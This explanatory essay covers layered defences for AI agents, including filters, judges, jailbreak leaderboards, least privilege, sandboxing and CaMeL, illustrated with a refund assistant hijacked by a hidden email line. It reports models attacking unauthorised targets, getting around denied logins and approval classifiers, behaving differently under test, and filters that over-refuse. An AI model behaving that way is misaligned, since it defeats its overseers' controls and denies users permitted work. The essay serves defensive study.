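The figures for Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's May 2026 system card. They cover a web-browsing agent in 129 test environments, with extended reasoning switched on. Anyone who saw only the 0.5% figure might credit the model with reliability that came mostly from the software around it.

The office tasks involved email, web browsing and sales software. Their instructions were ambiguous and their permissions confusing, but each task could be completed safely. The safeguard was a policy telling the model when to ask the user for approval. It cut Astra's unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). Because the policy is an instruction to the model, it is not a separate layer of defence. Anthropic similarly found that Opus 5 handled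 harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt than with no system prompt.

A new version of a model can also refuse harmful requests less reliably than earlier ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of how well the model's safeguards prevented biological misuse. With the separate filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, which earlier models had refused under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so users would have had some protection even if nobody had found the fault.

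### One failure in a thousand

Small failure rates add up. If each action fails with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An agent that takes 20 actions for each customer reaches 1,000 actions after 50 customers. Making the model ten times as reliable lowers the chance to about 10%, but it returns to about 63% at 10,000 actions.

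A model's failures under repeated prompt injection attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an earlier Claude model, which failed 4.7% of the time on one attempt. If attempts were independent, the model would fail at least once 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

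If failures come in clusters, the 63% in the first calculation is too high, but the expected number of failures is still one per 1,000 actions. The shop may pay few or no false claims for a year and then pay thirty in one morning because all thirty emails contain the same hidden line.

Injection tests measure failures per attack, and most customers aren't attackers, so the number of successful attacks also depends on how many the shop receives. If it receives ten injected emails a month and the model follows 0.2% of them, it can expect one success in about four years. At the same rate, a fraudster who sends 500 variations in a week can expect one success that week.

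### The case for relying on the model

Views of prompt injection formed in 2025 are out of date. In OpenAI's internal tests, Sol's failure rate against instructions in outside content was about 18 times Astra's. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. If failure rates keep falling this fast, outside safeguards could eventually do more harm, through delays and wrongly blocked actions, than they prevent.

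The stronger argument for the model is its judgement. Suppose a customer writes that her lamp sparked and burned her son's hand, and asks for her £38 back. The payment code approves the refund because the order exists, the amount is under the £50 cap and the money will go to the original card. Somebody also needs to tell her to unplug the lamp and warn the shop that others may be dangerous. The shop has no rule for this because nobody foresaw it, and the payment checks can't detect the danger, but a good model can notice it and tell the staff.

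OpenAI has some evidence that training can improve this kind of judgement. It gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and left an easier target, which they were not authorised to attack, in the surrounding test equipment. With the cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs. Astra did so in none, even though OpenAI had not built training exercises to match the test.

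In another test, however, the models met a barrier such as a denied login while doing office work. Astra tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in one test won't necessarily respect every restriction elsewhere. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra.

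OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main way to prevent misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional protection. This order of priority is reasonable and compatible with premise 1. Judgement is a reason to want a good model inside the system, but a model with good judgement can still be wrong in a particular case.

### How reliable is reliable enough

A model can do without outside layers when its expected failures cost less than the layers would. Suppose the refund assistant makes 20,000 decisions a year and gets 0.1% of them wrong. The cap limits each mistake to £50, so these 20 mistakes cost at most £1,000, and a further filter may not be worth buying. Without the cap, this calculation would not hold, because one mistake could cost far more than the other 19 together.

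Current models are therefore reliable enough on their own mainly where the task limits the damage they can do. They can suggest headlines, sort messages by topic or summarise a document for someone who has read it. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, with no tools and no access to private data, is probably reliable enough too.

Helping somebody make a biological weapon is at the other extreme. Suppose a developer expects 1,000 serious attempts a year and wants less than a 1% chance that any succeeds. If attempts are independent, the failure rate has to be below about 1 in 100,000. The 2.9% that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra is 2,900 times that. The comparison is rough, since the test uses strong attacks and getting an answer from a model is still far from having a weapon, but it could be far off and the failure rate would still be too high.

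Even a model that met the target would be hard to certify. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios, so its true rate could be as high as 2.3%, assuming that the scenarios resemble what the agent will meet in use. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and the developer would have to repeat them after each update. INSAG makes the same point about reactors that depend on one level of protection. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the inputs that the trials left out.

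## Filters and judges that check what goes in and what comes out

If a developer can't show by testing that its model fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, some of the protection has to come from elsewhere. According to Premise 3, safeguards outside the model can provide it. The safeguards closest to the model are filters and judges, which check its input and output text.

### One email on its way through

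Suppose the customer with the cracked lamp unknowingly forwards a receipt with the hidden line asking for refunds on ten other orders.

The input filter reads the email and the receipt and scores how likely they are to contain an attack. If the score is above a threshold the shop has chosen, the email never reaches the model. The filter may recognise the hidden line if it resembles attacks in its training data. But it has no information about how the model would respond, so it also blocks clumsy attacks that the model would have ignored. It also usually checks one message at a time, so it treats a fraudster's fortieth attempt like the first.

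Suppose the email gets through and the model follows the hidden line. It writes a friendly reply and requests eleven refunds.

The output filter checks what the model wrote, so it can catch a harmful answer without recognising the trick that produced it. This helps against requests for weapons, because there are many more ways to disguise the question than to write a usable answer. It helps the shop less, since each of the eleven refund requests looks like any other. An output filter that checks only the reply can also miss a harmful answer written in code words that the user set up in the question.

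The judge is a language model that compares the proposed action with what the user asked for. The customer wrote about one lamp, so ten of the refunds have no basis in her message, and the judge can block them. It can't check whether the lamp is really cracked, so it will approve a refund that matches a false claim. If the shop gives the judge the receipt as part of the customer's request, the hidden line may also look like something she asked for.

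### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the most detailed published account of how such filters work. It describes an input filter and an output filter that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Training starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The developers then add variants by translating the examples, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. They train smaller or similar language models on all this material to tell harmful text from harmless. If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules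 and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

The output filter updates its score with every word fragment and can stop an answer partway through. Users therefore don't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, whose results are easy to confuse. For the prototype, they offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No submission got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product.

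The improved version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, was practical to deploy. It cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the filters increased the computing needed by 23.7%. However, nobody had spent thousands of hours attacking this version.

The contest also gave some evidence about how much training and filters each contribute. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%, so the output filter stopped about three quarters of what had got past the input filter. These figures probably understate the value of training, because participants had disguised their questions so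 heavily to get past the filters that even the model with no safeguards seldom gave a harmful answer.

One submission seemed to beat the prototype completely, but the output filter had in fact flagged the answer. A bug in the surrounding software kept delivering up to 128 word fragments after the flag.

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because someone without scientific training needs correct answers at many stages of making a weapon. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent stages, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Their own version of this calculation is only an illustration. Partial answers can also help, and an attacker who gets stuck can try again or ask a different model.

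### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore raises 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.98\%$$

or about one in 102. Anyone who spent two minutes checking each alarm would need more than 330 hours to find the 99 real ones. This happens because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one. If one request in 100 were malicious, half of the same filter's alarms would be real. A seller's accuracy figures are therefore of limited use to a deployer who doesn't know how common attacks are.

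A second filter can help, but the result depends on how the two are combined. The table applies when the two filters are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Malicious requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 99 | 9,999 |
| Block only if both filters flag | 98 | 100 |
| Block if either filter flags | almost 100 | 19,898 |

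Requiring both filters to agree removes 99% of the false alarms and misses one more attack. It also saves money, because the second filter reads only the 10,098 requests that the first one flagged. If a cheap filter costs one unit per request and a better one costs 50, using them in sequence costs about 1.5 million units, compared with 50 million for running the better one on every request. Since a flag from the cheap filter only sends a request to the better one, developers can make the cheap filter very sensitive without inconveniencing users.

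In this arrangement, an attack that the first filter misses never reaches the better one. The arrangement makes a single layer more precise and reduces the compute it needs, but it does not add another layer. Two filters count as separate layers only if either can block a request by itself, in which case their false alarms add up.

It is also optimistic to assume that the two filters' errors are independent. If one wrongly flags a chemistry teacher's question, the other often will too. If the better filter cleared only 90% of the harmless requests it received, about 1,000 people would still be wrongly blocked.

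Anthropic's later filters work in sequence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a probe as the low-compute stage. A probe is a simple calculation on the numbers that a model produces internally as it reads and writes. It needs almost no extra compute, because the model has already produced those numbers. Its scores also correlate less with those of a separate filter than two separate filters' scores do with each other.

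Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of requests to the more compute-intensive filter, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, a million requests would lead to 55,000 closer checks and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million were malicious, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes, though still far fewer than 9,999.

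The newer filters also read each answer together with its question, which makes code words harder to use. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Serious breaches per million attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
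| A cheap filter, then a costlier one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a costlier filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings are impressive, though the paper's headline figures are a little flattering. The fortyfold cut in compute is measured against the most compute-intensive design in the table, and the saving over separate filters is about 29-fold. The paper also compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the separate filters in its own comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

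It is less certain that the final design is harder to break. Its rate comes from one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 28 per million, a range that includes the oldest design's 18.7. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the design with two filters in sequence, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic accepts in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

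### What wrong refusals cost

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked almost every question about biology. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints from users whose flagged questions included one about caterpillar metamorphosis and one about mitochondria.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this was deliberate. The company believed the model could significantly help somebody develop a biological weapon, and it did not yet have a more precise filter. Waiting for one would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. To reduce the disruption from false alarms, Anthropic sent flagged requests to a less capable model, which could often still answer them. A deployer with a fallback like this can reasonably use a more sensitive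 filter than a deployer that can only refuse.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In the company's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic said the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests, but the announcement didn't include a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety.

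Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 isn't suitable for professional biology research. A more accurate filter may not solve this. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so, as with phishing, a legitimate user and an attacker may need the same instructions. To address this, Anthropic checks who the researchers are and gives approved ones access to a version with fewer restrictions.

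Some of the reduction in false alarms can also come from changing what counts as harmful. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool should see about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity filters. This is partly because Anthropic now lets them use the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which it used to block.

Overblocking can drive customers away. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If some of them move to a model with weaker safeguards, an overcautious filter could make misuse easier.

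Anthropic initially hid another set of Fable 5's safeguards from users. Its explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2026)), was that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be stronger and takes longer to build. A hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic apologised, called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the interventions visible. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on complaints to expose wrongful refusals, but users can't complain about an intervention they don't know about.

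Scale AI's *Fortress*, like Artificial Analysis' index, counts wrong refusals as well as harmful answers. It has more than 1,000 adversarial prompts, each paired with a harmless counterpart.

### What it costs to break four developers' safeguards

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested flagship models from four developers with the same 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 designed by an expert (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

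| Model | Universal jailbreaks found by random search | Universal jailbreaks found with expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure comes from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It is a statistical lower bound, because the search found nothing, and it is about 245 times the cost for Grok. A jailbreak for cyber, Grok's weakest field, cost only $24 to find, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All these amounts are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal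 would pay.

The test measured each developer's whole set of safeguards. FAR.AI sent requests through the same interfaces that customers use and scored the text responses. A refusal could have come from the model's training, a filter or a monitor of the model's reasoning, so the results can't show how much the filters contributed. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. This is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both deployed such defences in 2025, but the two companies may also have trained their models better. To separate these effects, testers would need to switch off one safeguard at a time, which requires the developer's cooperation.

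Fable 5's biology result comes from a test FAR.AI ran in the week of 13 July, when the model's filter was still blocking almost all biology questions. The leaderboard counts only harmful answers, so a filter that blocks everything scores as well as a precise one.

Timm and colleagues also did not test agents or attacks that are adjusted repeatedly in response to the model's answers. iAfrica's account of Gray Swan's December results suggests that leaving out such attacks matters, because safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because FAR.AI's automatic grader missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked by hand. All four developers have released newer models since the test.

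Newer models were not always safer. Expert guidance produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other field.

FAR.AI's main worry is that attackers can switch to another model. If Claude refuses to help, they can spend $58 on Grok. Claude's filters still keep Anthropic's product from doing harm, but they protect the public only to the extent that other models are also well defended or too weak to be useful to attackers.

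A jailbreak's usefulness therefore matters as well as its price, and FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that considers their usefulness. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the draft scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and to use. Added capability matters most, and a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero on it, however cheap it is. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

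### A judge is also a language model

One objection to using a judge is that it has much the same weaknesses as the model it checks. Developers train both on similar text with similar methods, and the shop may even buy both from the same company, so a trick that fools one could easily fool the other.

But the judge can work from a separate context that leaves out the forwarded receipt, which the model has to read to do its job. If the judge sees only the customer's own message, the refund policy and the proposed refunds, the hidden line never reaches it directly. An attacker could still influence the judge indirectly if the proposed action contains text, for example by getting the model to write an email that includes a sentence aimed at the judge. For refunds, the shop can largely prevent this by giving the judge only the order numbers and amounts. It can't do the same for a letter, because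 the judge has to read the letter to check it.

The judge also has a narrower task than the model, because it only has to decide whether a refund follows from a message. The model has to understand the complaint, find the order, apply the policy and write a kind reply, and an attacker can exploit its training to be helpful. Developers can test the judge on thousands of examples with known answers and choose how strict to make it. If an attacker fools the judge, it can approve a bad action, but it has no tools to take one itself.

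These are good reasons to expect a judge to catch some of the model's mistakes, but we can't infer from them how many it will catch. A judge with a clean context and a simple question may still fail on the same inputs as the model. We can measure that overlap only by testing both on the same attacks.

Judges also raise false alarms, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of actions an agent takes. Suppose a judge wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions and the agent takes 20 such actions for each customer. If the errors are independent, about 18% of customers (1 − 0.99^20) will have at least one legitimate action blocked. The shop could reduce this number by using the judge only for refunds and other actions that are hard to undo.

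An agent may also get around its judge without fooling it. In tests before the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model "can still sometimes bypass approvals and auto-mode classifiers", which are automatic checks that replace a person's approval. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how often this happened. Even a judge with good judgement can prevent an action only if the action cannot go ahead without its approval. In the shop's case, the payment code has to reject any refund the judge has not approved, including one the assistant requests by another route.

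## Limiting what an AI system is able to do

Filters and judges have to recognise a bad message or action before they can stop it, but architectural limits don't depend on recognition. They are designed on the assumption that the model has already failed, so the shop has to consider what the assistant could do if a fraudster controlled it completely. If the assistant can refund any order to any card, the fraudster could empty the shop's account overnight. If it can refund only the sender's own orders, and only to the original card, the fraudster can get back only what they paid.

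Most of these limits are deterministic rules, meaning checks in ordinary code that give the same result for the same input and don't use model output to decide. A persuasive email has no effect on such code, but the code can have bugs and the shop can set its limits too loosely.

In July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* listed four weaknesses that the company's red team for AI agents had found repeatedly over six months. Nothing restricted who could use the agent, its tools could run any code, nothing limited its outgoing network connections, and it could read passwords and keys in plain text. NVIDIA didn't say how many agents it had tested or how many had each weakness, so the list doesn't show how common the weaknesses are. But each has a well-known remedy.

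### The confused deputy

Programs with too much permission caused trouble long before AI agents did. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a system directory that also held the company's billing records, so the engineers gave the compiler permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file and the billing records were lost.

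Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and no way to keep them apart. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, but it became dangerous when the compiler received an extra permission.

The refund assistant is also a deputy, because it can refund orders that the customer it is serving can't. The hidden line in the forwarded receipt exploits this extra permission. The remedy is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which for an agent usually means acting with the permissions of the person it is serving. While the assistant is answering one customer, the order system and the payment code should accept requests only for that customer's orders. The ten extra refunds then fail even if the model requests them.

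Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler could write the output only to that file.

To apply a customer's permissions, the shop has to know who the customer is. A sender's address is easy to fake, so the shop might ask customers to log in before it pays anything. However, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to verify who an agent is acting for.

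The NVIDIA team found agents that held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the company's internal network. Agents that answered only a short list of people were much harder to attack. A shop's assistant has to answer the public, so it can't use such a list, and the limits on each customer's permissions matter more.

### Sandboxes, network limits and keys

If the assistant runs scripts to read the photos and PDFs that customers attach, anyone who can influence the model's output may be able to run commands on the shop's server. NVIDIA regards this as the most damaging risk in an agent that attackers can reach, and recommends avoiding command-line tools wherever possible.

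A judge that reads each command gives limited protection. Installing a software package is a normal part of programming, so the judge will tend to allow it, but the package may contain any code. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes a similar problem with checks built into the agent's own software. They can inspect a command before it runs, but they can't control any other program the command starts. The operating system can, because programs rely on it to open files and connections, so NVIDIA wants it to enforce the sandbox.

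In the sandbox, the assistant can open an attachment and write to one working folder. NVIDIA also recommends stopping it from changing its own configuration files, even in that folder, because other software may later load them outside the sandbox. Isolation sometimes fails, as in July 2026, when supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so it is also worth limiting what an agent can reach from inside the sandbox.

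Network limits help restrict what an AI system can do. The safest default is to block every outgoing connection except the few the job requires. The refund assistant needs to reach the order system, the payment code and the mail server. If it follows a hidden instruction to send customer records to some other address, the connection fails.

Such limits forced NVIDIA's red team to work through the agent instead of connecting directly to the machine, which made the attacks slower and less reliable. But even with network limits in place, the team still got agents to reveal passwords and keys in their chat replies.

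An agent can't reveal a key it has never had. The shop's assistant sends a request that names an order, and the payment code then adds the payment provider's key, so the key never appears in the model's input or in the sandbox. If a task requires the agent to hold a credential, NVIDIA recommends a token that works only for that task and expires soon after.

### Limits on money and attempts

A daily spending limit restricts how much money can be lost each day, however often the model fails. If the only limit is a £50 cap on each refund, a fraudster who makes 200 false claims overnight can take £10,000. Adding a £500 daily limit on total refunds reduces the loss to £500 for each day before somebody notices, or £1,500 over a long weekend.

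Attackers can also use a daily limit to disrupt the service. A fraudster who uses up the £500 by nine in the morning leaves every honest customer waiting. A separate limit for each customer makes this harder.

Limiting the number of attempts makes a successful attack less likely as well as less damaging. If one injected email in 500 succeeds and the shop processes only five messages per customer per week, a fraudster can expect one success about every two years. The fraudster could open more accounts, but if the assistant discusses refunds only with customers who have placed an order, they would have to buy something with each new account.

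### Human approval

Some actions should require a person's approval because nobody can undo them. For example, a member of staff could approve large refunds and any message that includes personal details.

The main weakness of human approval is habit. NVIDIA warns that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions may start doing so without reading them. Suppose one request in 500 is fraudulent. A clerk who approves everything unread is right 499 times out of 500, and may not notice that the check has stopped working.

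Expertise doesn't prevent this kind of lapse. Willison (2025) recalls in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was tired from jet lag.

The shop can make approval more useful by asking for it less often and by choosing carefully what the clerk reads. If the approval screen shows the assistant's own explanation, an attacker who controls the assistant can write a convincing one. The screen should show the order, the amount and the customer's refund history, taken directly from the shop's records.

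NVIDIA adds that one approval shouldn't cover later actions of the same type, since a harmless connection may come before a harmful one. It also recommends that companies block some actions, such as editing the agent's configuration files, with no option for a user to approve them.

### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", described when an agent becomes especially dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave three conditions:

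- The agent has access to private data.
- It is exposed to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data out.

If an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, an attacker can write an instruction in that content, and the agent may follow it by collecting the data and sending it to the attacker. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker has no way to give the instruction, and without outside communication the agent can't send the data out.

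Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this problem, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack. A connector for the code-hosting service GitHub met all three conditions by itself. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, access private code and publish proposed changes.

The companies fixed most of these flaws quickly, usually by closing the route by which stolen data could leave. But users can recreate the danger by connecting several tools that are safe on their own. These routes can also be hard to recognise. For example, when software loads an image from the web, the image's address can carry stolen text to the server that hosts it.

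Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes something or communicates externally. Meta's version covers data theft as well as harmful changes that reveal no secrets, such as a false refund.

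Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack with a spam message. There are three permitted pairings:

| Property removed | What the email assistant may still do |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Read private mail and send messages, but process only emails from trusted senders, such as close friends |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Read anything and send messages, but only somewhere like a test environment with no real data |
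| Free action or communication | Read anything, including private mail, but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft |

The refund assistant's job requires all three properties because it reads emails from strangers, opens customers' orders and pays money. Meta says such an agent shouldn't operate autonomously and needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Payment code that checks the owner, the amount and the card is arguably reliable enough for small refunds.

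The assistant's replies are harder to validate. It has to answer whoever wrote to it, and that person may be the attacker, so the shop can't restrict replies to trusted recipients. The shop can instead reduce the private data available to the assistant. If the assistant can open only the sender's orders, it can't reveal anyone else's address.

Meta acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't address the agent's own mistakes, such as giving a legitimate customer the wrong refund because the model misread the order.

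An agent can also change its pairing partway through a task. In Meta's example, it browses the internet first, then permanently switches off communication before opening internal systems. The shop could similarly use one session to read the email and fill in a form, and a fresh session to act on the form. This fails if the form has a comments field, because the first session can copy the hidden line into it.

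### Separating instructions from data

Willison (2023) proposed a stricter version of this separation in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model has the tools and plans the work but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code passes the quarantined model's answers around under labels such as "summary 1", so the privileged model can have the summary displayed on screen without reading it.

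This protects the choice of actions, but not the data they use. If the privileged model plans to refund "the order mentioned in the email", a line hidden in that email can still make the quarantined model return the wrong order number.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this gap. In the original design, the user's request is trusted. The shop would have to treat its own standing instruction as the trusted request and the customer's email as data. CaMeL would then handle a refund as follows:

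1. The privileged model receives the shop's instruction and a description of the tools, but not the email. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan one step at a time.
3. When a step needs information from the email, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed form, such as an order number.
4. The interpreter labels the result with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the result inherits these labels.
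5. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against the shop's policies, then allows or blocks the action.

The plan might look like this:

```
email = get_email()
claim = ask_quarantined_model("Order number and problem?", email)
order = look_up_order(claim.order_number)
if claim.problem == "damaged":
    refund(order)
```

The plan includes only one refund, so the hidden line can't add ten more. It can still affect whether the refund happens, by changing the stated problem, and it can change which order the plan looks up. A policy that the order must belong to the sender prevents a refund on someone else's order. But neither CaMeL nor the judge can detect a customer who lies about a cracked lamp.

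CaMeL checks each policy only when the plan reaches the relevant tool. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the plan runs. Its software maps every path the plan could take and searches for one that breaks a rule, such as "no refund before an ownership check". If it finds one, it reports the path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. The software can also enforce rules about the whole task, such as requiring the assistant to close each complaint it opens or pass it to staff. Loops in the map can repeat any number of times, so the software sometimes rejects a safe plan.

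### How well CaMeL works

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or arranging a trip, and prompt injections meant to divert the agent. Two groups with rival designs have rerun CaMeL on it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used the 16 banking tasks with two models and repeated each task three times. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark.

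| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks in completed runs | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks, policy checks off (Garby and colleagues) | 5 of 622 | 67% and 71% |
| Banking tasks, policy checks on (Garby and colleagues) | 0 of 588 | 37.5% with both models |
| All tasks, adapted version (*SecureClaw*) | 0 of 629 | 30% |

The security results are excellent, but the assistant becomes much less useful. Neither group had much reason to tune CaMeL for the best score, and *SecureClaw*'s own design completed 61% of the same ordinary tasks. Still, CaMeL's policies prevented it from doing nearly half of the banking tasks it could do without them.

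Many of these tasks require untrusted data to affect a sensitive action. If a user asks an agent to find a friend's bank details on a website and send $50, the details have to come from the website, so a strict policy would block the payment. Garby and colleagues let their own agent approve specific uses of untrusted data when it writes the plan, before it has read anything an attacker could control. With one model, the agent completed 75% of the tasks, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking data can't prevent this, because the agent did what the user asked.

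The results with the policies off show how much protection comes from planning before reading. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needed an action that would normally never appear in the plan. The one exception was a task that asked the privileged model to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool, which gave control back to whoever had written the file.

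Garby and colleagues also found faults in CaMeL's code. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text could make the interpreter treat it as trusted. Deterministic checks are predictable, but bugs in their code can make them fail.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes data to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies set. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request, and the notification agent treated the whole request as trusted. It sent the summary to both the colleague and the attacker.

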